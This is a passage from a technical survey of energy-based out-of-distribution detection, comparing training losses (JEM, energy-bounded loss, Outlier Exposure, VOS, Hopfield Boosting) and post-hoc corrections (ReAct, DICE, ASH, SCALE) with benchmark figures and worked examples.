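For p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the sum of squares is 0.54. The energy changes by −0.16s if the first class is correct, +0.34s if the second is, and +0.44s if the third is. If the three labels occur as often as the classifier predicts, the average change is 0.7 × (−0.16s) + 0.2 × 0.34s + 0.1 × 0.44s = 0. The changes cancel in the same way for any set of probabilities. Training lowers the energy on average only while the correct labels are more predictable than the classifier's probabilities imply.

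A classifier that fits its training set well ranks the correct class first for nearly every training example, so most training steps lower the energy of the input they use. But a density model must also assign high energy to inputs unlike the training data. Maximum-likelihood training raises the energy of samples drawn from the model, whereas the cross-entropy loss has no term for inputs outside the training set. The same weights determine the energy of every input, so a step that lowers the energy of a cat photograph may also lower that of an image of a house number.

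### Training the same quantity as a density

Grathwohl and colleagues added the missing term. Their model, JEM (short for Joint Energy-based Model), uses the same energy as Liu and colleagues with T = 1, but its training maximises

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x).

The first term gives the usual cross-entropy loss. For the second, each training iteration generates images by taking 20 small, noisy steps toward lower energy, starting from an image saved in an earlier iteration or, 5% of the time, from random noise. The update then lowers the energy of real images and raises that of the generated ones. Shifting the logits by c(x) now changes the loss, so training constrains the energy.

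If the energy score detects OOD inputs because it tracks density, this training should help. The table gives AUROC in per cent for models trained on CIFAR-10. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. Glow is a normalising flow, a generative model that computes its density exactly.

| Model and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, energy | 91 | 87 | 78 |
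| Ordinary classifier, softmax confidence | 93 | 85 | 62 |
| JEM, softmax confidence | 89 | 87 | 79 |
| JEM, density | 67 | 67 | 75 |
| Du and Mordatch's generator, density | 63 | 50 | 70 |
| Glow with class labels, density | 7 | 51 | 53 |

The first row comes from Liu and colleagues and the others from Grathwohl and colleagues. On SVHN, the ordinary classifier's energy is 24 points ahead of JEM's density. This gap puzzled one of the 2020 referees.

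But the two classifiers also differ in other ways. Grathwohl and colleagues trained JEM without batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales activations during training, and added noise to the training images. JEM classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 94.8% for Liu and colleagues' network. Comparing JEM's softmax confidence with its density avoids these differences, because both come from the same weights. Confidence had a higher AUROC than density on all three sets, by 22 percentage points on SVHN. This makes it hard to attribute the good results of ordinary classifiers to density, which they were never trained to model.

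The comparison does not show why JEM's density was a weak score. JEM may have learned the density badly, since 20 steps give only approximate samples, and Grathwohl and colleagues report that training regularly diverged and had to be restarted. Density may also be a poor score for images. Glow has no such sampling problem, yet it ranked nearly all house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10 images. A referee for Liu and colleagues asked whether an energy aligned with the density would have the same known failures as density models.

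One reason for such failures is that the points of highest density may not look like typical samples. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. In a standard Gaussian distribution with that many dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but the squared distance of a sample from the centre averages 3,072, so almost no samples fall near it. A detector that scores inputs by density would still rate the centre as the most likely to be in-distribution.

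Grathwohl and colleagues therefore also tried the steepness of the log-density as a score, reasoning that density changes rapidly around a point that is likely but not typical. For JEM, this raised the AUROC from 67% to 83% on SVHN and from 67% to 82% on CIFAR-100.

In their own comparison, Liu and colleagues list figures for two generative models, Glow and Du and Mordatch's, that match Grathwohl and colleagues' results for softmax confidence, not for density. The AUROC of 43% on SVHN given earlier for Du and Mordatch's model is one of these confidence results. That model's density did better, at 63%, but Glow's density did far worse than its confidence, at 7% against 64%.

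### Assumptions that restore the density reading

Morteza and Li turned their Gaussian example into a detector called GEM. Like the Mahalanobis detector, it fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, with one covariance matrix for all classes. It uses the quadratic logits above in place of the classifier's own. If the features follow these distributions and the classes are equally common, the energy equals the negative log-density of the features plus a constant. If some classes are more common than others, weighting each term by its class's frequency gives the same result.

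The guarantee covers the density of the features, not of the images. Two very different images can have the same features, and GEM then gives them the same score.

GEM used the same networks and six OOD sets as the 2020 experiments. Average results, in per cent, were:

| Score | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 33.01 | 91.88 | 73.60 | 79.56 |
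| Mahalanobis | 36.96 | 93.24 | 57.01 | 82.70 |
| GEM | 37.21 | 93.23 | 57.03 | 82.67 |

On CIFAR-100, GEM was much better than the energy score, which Morteza and Li present as support for their theory. But the Mahalanobis detector did as well as GEM, even though it uses only the distance to the nearest class, which Morteza and Li prove does not match the density. They explain the similar results by the same log K bound that keeps the negative energy close to the largest logit. The improvement on CIFAR-100 therefore comes from measuring distances between features, and matching the density exactly adds no visible improvement. On CIFAR-10, the energy score had a lower FPR95 than GEM, although it is not guaranteed to match the density.

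Morteza and Li also studied when detection is hard even if the Gaussian assumptions hold. In simulations with OOD features centred at the origin, FPR95 fell as the class means moved away from the origin, and rose with the number of dimensions and classes. Adding classes raises FPR95 because the origin is closer to every class mean in this set-up than the means are to one another, so each extra class adds more to the score of a typical OOD input than to that of an ID input from another class.

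Burapacheep and Li instead remove the problem by training the network to give every feature vector a length of 1. If the Gaussian classes spread equally in all directions, the term that linear logits leave out depends only on the length of the feature vector, so it is the same for every input when all lengths are 1. Burapacheep and Li use the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a Gaussian on a sphere. The density of each class falls exponentially as the angle from its mean direction grows. They prove that, under this distribution and with equally common classes, the log-density of the features is a constant plus a multiple of the negative energy.

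This result also depends on the features following the assumed distribution. The training loss is still the cross-entropy of the labels, which rewards separating the classes but does not directly measure how the features are distributed within each class.

### Comparisons with trained energy models

In *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) compared an ordinary classifier, scored by its energy, with models trained to represent a density. They trained energy-based models by three methods, of which contrastive divergence is the closest to JEM's, and used normalising flows as a further baseline. Besides images, they tested two tabular datasets, Segment and Sensorless Drive, with some classes left out of training to serve as OOD data. The results below are AUPR in per cent, with ID as the positive class.

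| ID data | OOD data | Classifier energy | Contrastive divergence | Normalising flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 63 | 51 | 58 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 64 | 44 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 48 | 61 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, unscaled pixels | 31 | 58 | 100 |
| Segment | left-out class | 33 | 98 | 99 |
| Sensorless Drive | left-out classes | 33 | 73 | 94 |

The classifier's energy outperformed all the other scores on CIFAR-100, whose images closely resemble CIFAR-10, but it failed badly on the tabular data. The comparison may favor the energy-based models, because Elflein and colleagues selected them by how well they detected OOD validation data, but stopped training the classifier based on its accuracy. Some results also varied widely between runs, such as the 61% on SVHN, which has a standard deviation of 25 points.

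The test with unscaled pixels is the clearest evidence against treating the energy score as a measure of density. Elflein and colleagues left the pixel values between 0 and 255 instead of scaling them to the small range used in training. The classifier's AUPR was 30.69% in every run. With equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, the lowest possible AUPR is 1 − log 2, or about 30.69%, reached when every OOD input ranks as more familiar than every ID input. The linear logits in the table for Morteza and Li's example fail in the same way, because their energy keeps falling as inputs move away from the data.

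Elflein and colleagues then added the cross-entropy loss to their energy-based models, as JEM does. Averaged over the three methods, this raised AUPR on real OOD data by about 30% relative to the same models without labels, but lowered it by about 12% on artificial inputs such as noise and constant images. Giving the cross-entropy loss more weight made the models assign exponentially rising density to points far from the training data.

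Training the energy-based models on a classifier's features instead of pixels improved AUPR by 54% on real OOD images and by 11% on artificial ones. Models trained without labels assigned higher density to smoother noise images, while a model trained with labels did not. Elflein and colleagues conclude that labels help because they make the network learn features related to an image's content. An ordinary classifier also has such features, which can explain why it detects real OOD images well even where its energy tracks density poorly.

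### Whether detectors ask the right question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that scores computed from logits measure how uncertain a classifier is about which known label to choose, whereas detection requires determining whether the input comes from another distribution. The two can differ because an ID image can be ambiguous and an OOD image can fit one of the labels well.

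Li and colleagues found both cases with classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes. When they compared only these with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of other classes, the logit scores reached an AUROC of only about 60%. For OOD images of striped textures, the scores performed close to chance. Across 14 models, the logit scores, including energy, had an average FPR95 above 60%.

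The criticism that a score measures label uncertainty applies fully to softmax confidence but only partly to energy. Two inputs with the same label probabilities can have different energies if their mean logits differ. But to the extent that the mean logit is constant across inputs, energy also depends only on the label probabilities.

Another of their objections applies fully to energy. Logits are computed from features, so no logit score can separate inputs whose features overlap. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats' features, because training had not required the network to tell the two apart.

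Li and colleagues also reject density as the ideal score. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is OOD are proportional to p(x | OOD)/p(x), where p(x) is the ID density, so scoring by density alone ignores the numerator. In their example, ID data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD data follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. Ranking by the exact ID density gives an AUROC of 85.5%, because 2 and −2 get the same score. Ranking larger values of x as more likely to be OOD gives 92.1%.

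This better ranking requires knowing where the OOD data lie. If their mean were −2, the ranking's AUROC would fall to 7.9%, while density would still give 85.5%. If OOD inputs were spread evenly over the input space, p(x | OOD) would be constant and density would give the best possible ranking. But whether inputs are spread evenly depends on how we measure them. Data spread evenly over brightness are not spread evenly over its logarithm, so the density ranking can change with the choice of scale, while the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x) does not.

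Li and colleagues' experiments also count against the idea that a more accurate density estimate makes a better detector. They fitted Gaussian distributions to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, as GEM and the Mahalanobis detector do, and then gradually replaced the fitted covariance matrix with the identity matrix. As they did this, the Gaussians fit the ID features steadily worse but detected OOD inputs steadily better.

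They recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, which requires some knowledge of what OOD inputs look like. Examples of OOD inputs help only if they resemble the ones that arrive later. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "OOD" class. It classified bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice.

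## Training a classifier to separate energies

An ordinary classifier gives unfamiliar inputs a high energy only as a side effect of its training, so Liu and colleagues also proposed a loss that trains the energies directly. This loss requires auxiliary outliers, which are OOD training examples kept separate from the OOD test sets. The outliers need no labels.

### The energy-bounded loss

Training starts from an already trained classifier and minimises

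L = cross-entropy on ID examples + λ · L_energy,

where L_energy is the sum of two averages:

- over ID examples, max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)²
- over auxiliary outliers, max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

The margin m_in is an upper limit for ID energies, and m_out is a lower limit for outlier energies. The loss penalizes an energy only if it violates its limit, and the penalty is the square of its distance from that limit, so the two terms are called squared hinge losses.

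For CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues used m_in = −23, m_out = −5 and λ = 0.1. The CIFAR-10 image and house number from the earlier example have energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The image's penalty is (−11.19 + 23)² = 139.5. If the house number were an auxiliary outlier, its penalty would be (−5 + 7.11)² = 4.5. The slope of each penalty is twice the distance to the limit, 23.6 for the image and 4.2 for the house number, so the first training steps mainly push ID energies down.

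The energy-bounded loss also constrains the constant that can be added to all of an input's logits without changing the cross-entropy. But it does not turn the energy into a density, because it only requires energies to fall on the correct side of a limit.

Liu and colleagues also tried a hinge loss with one margin, max(0, E(x_in) − E(x_out) + m). The difference between the two energies could be stable, but the energies themselves were not. A likely reason is that adding 100 to every energy changes neither this loss nor the cross-entropy, so with m = 18, energies of −23 and −5 give the same loss as 77 and 95. Two separate margins fix the level of the energies as well as the gap between them, and Liu and colleagues found training with them more stable.

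The paper's main text swaps the candidate ranges for the two margins, giving m_in between −7 and −3 and m_out between −27 and −15. With those settings, the loss would be zero for any energy between the margins, for ID images and outliers alike, so it would not separate them. The chosen values, given in the appendix, are m_in = −23 for CIFAR-10 and −27 for CIFAR-100, with m_out = −5 for both. Results changed little with m_out, but setting m_in too low made training harder.

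These values suit particular networks. For others, Liu and colleagues suggest choosing margins near the pre-trained model's mean energies for ID and OOD samples.

### Comparison with Outlier Exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, had already trained detectors with auxiliary outliers. For classifiers, their method trains the network to give each outlier equal probabilities for all K classes. The loss for an outlier x is

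−(1/K) Σᵢ log p(i | x),

which has its minimum, log K, when all the logits are equal. By the identity in the previous section, this loss equals −E(x) minus the mean logit. Outlier Exposure therefore raises an outlier's energy only relative to its mean logit. If all ten logits of an outlier equal 20, its Outlier Exposure loss is already as low as possible, although its energy is −22.3. The energy-bounded loss would charge (−5 + 22.3)², or about 299, for the same outlier.

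Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same WideResNet classifiers with each loss for 10 epochs (passes through the training data). They scored the networks trained with the first loss by softmax confidence and those trained with the second by energy, so the comparison changes both the loss and the score. All figures are percentages averaged over the six OOD test sets from the earlier experiments.

| Method | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 test error |
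|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no fine-tuning | 33.01 | 5.16 | 73.60 | 24.04 |
| Outlier Exposure | 8.53 | 5.32 | 58.10 | 24.30 |
| Energy-bounded loss | 3.32 | 4.87 | 47.55 | 24.58 |

Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 comes from training with auxiliary outliers, since Outlier Exposure, which also uses them, removes about three quarters of the errors left by the plain energy score. On CIFAR-100, the energy-bounded loss had an average FPR95 10.55 points lower than Outlier Exposure. Without SVHN, where it reduced FPR95 from 65.91% to 28.97%, the average difference is 5.3 points. The Mahalanobis detector, which used no auxiliary outliers, did better than the energy-bounded loss on three of the six CIFAR-100 test sets. On LSUN-Resize, it accepted 21% of OOD images as in-distribution, compared with 65% for the energy-bounded loss.

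Classification error hardly changed after fine-tuning. The CIFAR-10 error is 4.87% in the paper's table but 4.98% in its text, and Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once, with a fixed random seed. Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point are therefore not evidence that the loss helps or harms classification.

In later comparisons with repeated runs, the energy-bounded loss also gave better detection than Outlier Exposure, but not under every training schedule. Hofmann, Schmid and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers five times with each method. The energy-bounded loss had a lower average FPR95 (3.73%, against 5.84% for Outlier Exposure) but also lower classification accuracy (91.3%, against 94.8%). They trained the networks for 100 epochs instead of fine-tuning them briefly, which may explain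 why accuracy fell more than in 2020.

*Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Choi, Jeong and Choi, 2023) reports results on a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes. After fine-tuning, FPR95 was 33.79% with the energy-bounded loss and 51.74% with Outlier Exposure. When networks were trained from scratch, the energy-bounded loss did worse, with 40.88% against 34.65% for Outlier Exposure. The energy-bounded loss therefore seems best suited to its original use, fine-tuning a classifier that has already been trained.

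### The outliers used in 2020

The auxiliary outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset scraped from the web. Its creators at MIT withdrew it in 2020 because it contained derogatory labels and offensive images, and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. Repeating the 2020 experiments exactly is therefore hard to justify.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich offer a cleaned subset of 300,000 images in their code repository, *outlier exposure*. They removed images that belong to CIFAR, Places or LSUN classes, and images with divisive metadata. Liu and colleagues report removing only the images that appear in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so their outliers may have included the kinds of scenes found in Places365 and LSUN, which supplied three of their six test sets.

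Hofmann and colleagues used a low-resolution version of ImageNet instead, and all nine training methods they compared had an FPR95 of 0.2% or less on LSUN-Resize and iSUN. They suspect that resizing left artefacts that make these images easy to detect. Averages over the usual six sets therefore include two that hardly distinguish between methods trained with outliers.

### Making outliers from the classifier's features

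*VOS* (Virtual Outlier Synthesis; Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) generates outliers instead of collecting them. It fits a distribution to the features of each training class and samples points from its low-likelihood region. Because these points are feature vectors rather than images, the last layer can compute their logits and energies directly.

VOS also replaces the fixed margins. A learned function φ converts the energy into a single number, and the sigmoid σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) converts that number into the probability that the input is ID. The added loss is binary cross-entropy:

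- for a real ID example, −log σ(φ(E))
- for a synthetic outlier, −log(1 − σ(φ(E)))

Training can thus learn the boundary on the energy scale, so nobody has to choose m_in and m_out. VOS lowered FPR95 on object detectors by up to 9.36% compared with the previous best method, according to *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), which reprints the VOS paper as a chapter.

For image classifiers, VOS can improve only slightly on the plain energy score. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reports an average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 of 45.97% for VOS and 48.24% for the plain energy score. On CIFAR-100, the figures are 54.32% and 56.26%. A synthetic point just outside a class's features may not resemble the features of any real unfamiliar image. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) continues this approach by constraining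 where the synthetic outliers lie.

### Weighting uneven outliers

A classifier assigns auxiliary outliers unevenly across its classes; for example, it may label many of them "ship" and few "frog". The ordinary energy-bounded loss treats all outliers alike, but Choi and colleagues penalise outliers more heavily if they resemble the classes most often assigned to outliers.

They first run the trained classifier on the auxiliary set and record the share qᵢ of outliers that it assigns to each class i. For an outlier x they then compute

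Z(x) = Σᵢ p(i | x) qᵢ,

and replace the outlier term with

Z(x) · max(0, m_out + αZ(x) − E(x))².

Both the margin and the weight now grow with Z. The published equations have the energy and the margin in the opposite order, which would penalise outliers for high energy. The form above follows Liu and colleagues' sign convention and the paper's description of the margin.

Suppose that the classifier assigns 40% of outliers to "ship" and 5% to "frog", with α = 10 and m_out = −5. An outlier confidently classified as a ship has Z = 0.4, which raises its limit to −1. At an energy of −7, its loss is 0.4 × 6² = 14.4. An outlier with the same energy that is confidently classified as a frog has a limit of −4.5 and a loss of 0.05 × 2.5² = 0.31. In practice, another parameter, γ, adjusts how equal the shares qᵢ are before the calculation.

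On the version of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes, this change lowered average FPR95 from 33.79% to 30.60% and raised accuracy from 74.53% to 76.22%, averaged over six runs. Reversing the weights, so that outliers resembling the rarer classes counted more, raised FPR95 to 39.82%. This supports Choi and colleagues' explanation, since a benefit from extra parameters alone would not depend on the direction of the weighting. On ordinary CIFAR-10, FPR95 fell only from 14.82% to 14.51%, and accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points.

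### Concentrating on outliers near the boundary

Most images in a large auxiliary set look nothing like the training data, so a network soon learns to separate the two and gains little from seeing more such images. Hopfield Boosting (Hofmann et al.) samples difficult outliers more often. It judges difficulty by comparing an example's features with stored features of ID examples and auxiliary outliers.

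The comparison uses the log-sum-exp function again, but on similarities between feature vectors instead of on logits. Write A for the summed exponentials of an example's similarities to the stored ID features, each similarity multiplied by a constant β, and B for the same sum over the stored outliers. The boundary energy is

E_b = (1/β) log[AB / (A + B)²].

If the two sets are equally large, A/(A + B) estimates the probability p that the example is ID, and E_b is (1/β) log[p(1 − p)]. This energy is highest at p = 0.5 and low for both clear ID examples and clear outliers, so it does not follow the convention that lower energy means a more familiar example.

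Hopfield Boosting uses E_b twice:

1. It draws auxiliary outliers with probability proportional to p(1 − p). An outlier with p = 0.5 is then about 25 times as likely to appear as one with p = 0.01.
2. It replaces L_energy with the average of E_b over the batch, so that training moves both kinds of example away from the boundary.

At test time, the score is (1/β) log(A/B), which is high for familiar inputs. The detector therefore has to store features of both kinds. Hofmann and colleagues used 50,000 of each, which made a ResNet-18's forward pass take 7.5% longer.

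On CIFAR-10, average FPR95 was 0.92%, compared with 3.73% for the energy-bounded loss. It rose to 1.46% when random sampling replaced weighted sampling, so the focus on difficult outliers accounts for only part of the gain. With ImageNet-1K as ID data and outliers from the larger ImageNet-21K, average FPR95 was 36.60%, compared with 51.60% for the energy-bounded loss. But the energy-bounded loss did better on Textures, at 29.67% compared with 44.59%.

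Some of the remaining errors may be images that the detector was right to accept. Hofmann and colleagues looked at the Places365 images that their CIFAR-10 detector accepted most confidently, and many contained aeroplanes, horses or cars, which are CIFAR-10 classes.

### Using altered training images as outliers

Wu, Ye and colleagues alter the training images instead of using external outliers. They rotate the images, cut out or rearrange parts, add blur or noise, or reduce them to edges. They assume that the altered images lie between the ID data and real OOD images in the network's feature space.

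They first applied the two-margin loss to these images, then proposed an "energy-barrier" loss:

−log σ((E(x_altered) − E(x_in))/β).

With β = 10, the loss is 0.69 if both energies are equal and 0.13 if the altered image's energy is 20 higher. The formula printed in the paper is missing its minus sign, so training with that version would push the energy difference in the wrong direction.

Wu, Ye and colleagues changed the loss because of the partition function, Z. Once a classifier is trained, log Z is the same for every input and does not affect how scores rank. During training, however, log Z changes, so lowering an ID input's energy does not necessarily raise its probability under the model. Taking the difference between two energies cancels log Z. This argument assumes the goal is maximum likelihood, but a detector can also separate energies without maximizing likelihood. Because the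 new loss depends only on a difference, it does not fix the overall energy level, and neither does the one-margin loss that Liu and colleagues found less stable.

Wu, Ye and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a linear last layer whose weight vectors have length at most B. Moving a feature vector by a distance d changes its energy by at most Bd. If an altered image's energy is more than Bd + γ above an ID image's, then any OOD image whose feature vector is within d of the altered image's has an energy more than γ above the ID image's. The guarantee doesn't cover OOD images that are far from every altered image, and the researchers acknowledge that a trained classifier may not satisfy its assumption.

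The energy-barrier loss lowered average FPR95 from 49.78% to 39.25% with CIFAR-100 as ID data, but only from 15.61% to 15.33% with CIFAR-10. The two versions also used different learning rates and loss weights, so the loss may not explain the whole improvement. On the near-OOD test of a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 images, the loss made detection worse, with an FPR95 of 69.94% compared with 59.21% for the plain energy score. Wu, Ye and colleagues suggest that some altered CIFAR-100 images overlap with CIFAR-10 images. In deeper networks, the loss improved detection on this pair.

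### How closely the auxiliary outliers must match

Wu, Ye and colleagues also measured the effect of the choice of outliers. Their classifier recognised handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST), and the OOD test images were handwritten digits (MNIST).

| Training outliers | AUROC on MNIST |
|---|---|
| None | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 91.4% |
| EMNIST handwritten characters | 99.8% |
| Altered KMNIST images | 98.6% |

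Using colour photographs as outliers improved results by less than two points, while using handwriting similar in style to the ID data nearly eliminated ranking errors. Altered training images worked almost as well as the handwriting, perhaps because they keep the style of the ID data.

Li and colleagues found a similar limit with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using small photographs as auxiliary outliers. Outlier Exposure improved detection on most test sets with new classes, but not on MNIST. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes whose appearance had changed (covariate shift). The lost accuracy could outweigh the gain in detection for an operator who needs the classifier to keep working under such changes.

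A perfect score can also reflect a close match between training and test outliers. Bui and Yu (2021), in *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code*, applied the two-margin loss to networks that classify C programs by the task they perform. For a network that takes a program's syntax tree as input, FPR95 (with OOD as the positive class) fell from 68.62% to 0.00%. But the auxiliary outliers and the test outliers were random parts of the same sample from Project CodeNet, a public collection of programs, while the ID programs came from another collection. The network could have learned any consistent difference between the two collections, so the result does not show how well it would detect programs from a third collection. The paper also repeats the swapped margin ranges.

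### Text and graphs

Voice and text assistants face the same problem when a user asks for something the assistant doesn't support. In *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2022) tested energy training on CLINC, a set of short requests with 150 known intents. The training data included 100 OOD requests, far fewer examples than in the auxiliary sets used for images.

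They chose the one-margin loss, max(0, m + E(x_in) − E(x_out)), with m = 19. Their main measure was the F1 score for OOD requests, averaged over five runs. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged requests that are OOD and the share of OOD requests that are flagged. On the full dataset, F1 rose from 69.64% with the plain energy score to 74.06% after energy training. With half as many training requests per intent, it rose from 66.52% to 72.98%.

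So the one-margin loss can work, and small changes to m made little difference in this experiment. But the experiment does not settle whether one margin is better than two, because Wu, Zeng and colleagues never combined the two-margin loss with the energy score. With softmax confidence, F1 was 59.96% after training with one margin and 56.86% with two. The auxiliary and test requests also came from the same benchmark, and the researchers chose the threshold with the best F1 on validation data that included another 100 OOD requests. Developers without examples of the requests their assistant will have to refuse could not set its threshold this way.

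The two-margin loss remains in use for text. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) includes it among three losses for detecting text written by language models, and treats human writing as the outliers. *AOE* (2026) instead modifies Outlier Exposure by recalibrating the labels it assigns to outliers, and scores inputs with softmax confidence.

The two-margin loss limits ID energies from above and outlier energies from below, but lets both become arbitrarily extreme in the other direction. This can cause another problem in graphs, such as networks of papers linked by citations, where some detectors combine each node's energy with those of its neighbours. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) shows that extreme energies then distort the scores of nearby nodes. For example, if an ID node with an energy of −100 is linked to an OOD node at −4, averaging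 the two equally gives the OOD node a score of −52, far below an ID limit of −23.

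## Corrections to the energy score and results on shared benchmarks

Altering a classifier's last hidden layer before computing the logits can also improve the energy score, without retraining the classifier. Four such corrections appeared between 2021 and 2023: ReAct, DICE, ASH and SCALE. They keep the energy formula but change the logits that go into it.

### How a few large activations lower the energy

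The last hidden layer outputs one number per unit, h₁, …, h_m, called activations. The logit of class k is a weighted sum of these plus a constant:

f_k = Σⱼ w_kj hⱼ + b_k.

One very large activation adds a large amount to every logit for which its weight is positive. The energy is close to minus the largest logit, so a single large activation can give an unfamiliar input a low energy even if the other activations are small.

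*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) reported the average activation of each unit in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On ID images, the averages were nearly the same for every unit. On OOD images, which were plant photographs from iNaturalist, they varied widely and some were very high.

Sun and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation contributes to the unusually high activations on OOD images. It rescales each unit using the mean and variance recorded on the training images, which may not match those of OOD images. When they recomputed these statistics from a batch of OOD images, the high activations disappeared, and AUROC on iNaturalist rose from 89.95% to 99.59%. A working detector cannot use this method because it requires identifying the OOD images beforehand. Networks with two other kinds of normalisation showed similar activation patterns, so batch normalisation cannot be the only cause.

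### ReAct: clipping activations

ReAct replaces every activation hⱼ with min(hⱼ, c), then computes the logits and energy as usual. Suppose four units feed the logits of two classes, with weights (3, 2, 0, 1) for class A, (0, 1, 3, 2) for class B, and no bias terms. The table shows the results of applying ReAct with c = 1 to two invented inputs.

| Input | Activations | Logits of A and B | Energy |
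|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 1.2, 1.0, 0.2, 0.1 | 5.7, 1.8 | −5.72 |
| OOD | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 3.5 | 4.2, 7.5 | −7.54 |
| ID, clipped | 1.0, 1.0, 0.2, 0.1 | 5.1, 1.8 | −5.14 |
| OOD, clipped | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 1.0 | 1.7, 2.5 | −2.87 |

Before clipping, the OOD input has lower energy than the ID input because its fourth unit alone contributes 2 × 3.5 = 7 to the logit of class B. Clipping raises the OOD energy by 4.67 and the ID energy by only 0.58, so the OOD input then has the higher energy, as it should.

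Sun and colleagues set the clipping threshold c at the 90th percentile of activations on ID data, so clipping changes about one ID activation in ten. They chose the percentile from seven candidates, using images of random noise as validation data. On ImageNet, ReAct lowered average FPR95 from 58.41% to 31.43% over four OOD sets: iNaturalist, Textures, and scenes from SUN and Places365. The gain was smallest on Textures, where FPR95 fell from 53.72% to 47.30%. Clipping at the 65th percentile raised the average to 74.62%, which is worse than no clipping. With a ResNet-18, FPR95 fell from 71.93% to 59.61% on CIFAR-100 but only from 35.60% to 32.91% on CIFAR-10.

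Sun and colleagues also argue theoretically that if OOD activations have a longer upper tail than ID activations, clipping reduces their average more. To extend this to the logits, they assume that each class's weights have a positive sum. They treat this assumption as harmless because adding a constant to all the weights leaves the class probabilities unchanged. However, adding the constant does change the energy, because it adds a multiple of Σⱼ hⱼ to every logit.

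### DICE: dropping weights

Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, remove weights instead of clipping activations. They first measure how much each unit contributes to each class on average over the ID training data:

V_kj = average of w_kj hⱼ(x).

DICE keeps the weights with the largest values of V_kj and sets the rest, a fraction p of all the weights, to zero. This removes weights that contribute little to a class and those that lower its logit.

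If the ID input in the example above is typical, its four units contribute 3.6, 2.0, 0 and 0.1 to class A, and 0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 to class B. With p = 0.5, DICE keeps the four largest of these eight contributions, so it drops the fourth unit for both classes. The ID energy becomes −5.62 and the OOD energy becomes −1.30.

Sun and Li also used noise images to choose p, and settled on 0.7 for ImageNet and 0.9 for CIFAR. On ImageNet, DICE lowered average FPR95 from 58.41% to 34.75%, and combining DICE with ReAct lowered it further to 27.25%. The exact value of p mattered little, since removing 10% of the weights already lowered FPR95 to 40.25%.

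Sun and Li attribute the gain to reduced variance. A logit is a sum of contributions, so if these are independent, dropping some of them reduces its variance. This cannot be the whole explanation, because it applies equally to dropping weights at random, which raised FPR95 to 76.28%. Dropping the weights with the smallest magnitude gave 52.81%, so the result also depends on which weights remain. On CIFAR-100, DICE also widened the gap between the average largest logits of ID and OOD images, from 6.67 to 7.92 at p = 0.9.

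### ASH and SCALE: pruning and rescaling

ReAct and DICE both need statistics from ID data. ASH (activation shaping), which Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, uses only the activations of the input itself. It finds their p-th percentile and sets every activation below it to zero. Three versions treat the remaining activations differently:

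- ASH-P leaves them unchanged.
- ASH-B gives them all the same value, chosen so that the layer's total stays the same as before pruning.
- ASH-S multiplies them by exp(r), where r = Q/Q_p. Here Q is the sum of all the activations before pruning, and Q_p is the sum of those that remain.

The best results on ImageNet came from p = 65 for ASH-B and p = 90 for ASH-S, which removes nine activations in ten.

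*Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces SCALE, which calculates the same factor exp(r) but multiplies all the activations by it and prunes none. Xu and colleagues set p to 85 using validation data. They state that the scaling cannot change the predicted label, but this is guaranteed only if the constants b_k are zero or equal, because SCALE does not multiply them. Accuracy on ImageNet did stay at 76.18%.

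Without the constants, multiplying the activations by s = exp(r) multiplies every logit by s. The new energy is

−log Σᵢ exp(s fᵢ) = s · E_{1/s}(x),

where E_{1/s} is the ordinary energy at temperature 1/s. After a ReLU, r is at least 1, so the temperature is at most 0.37 and the energy is close to minus the largest logit. SCALE therefore ranks inputs roughly by their largest logit times exp(r). The factor is small when a few units hold most of the total activation and larger when many units share it.

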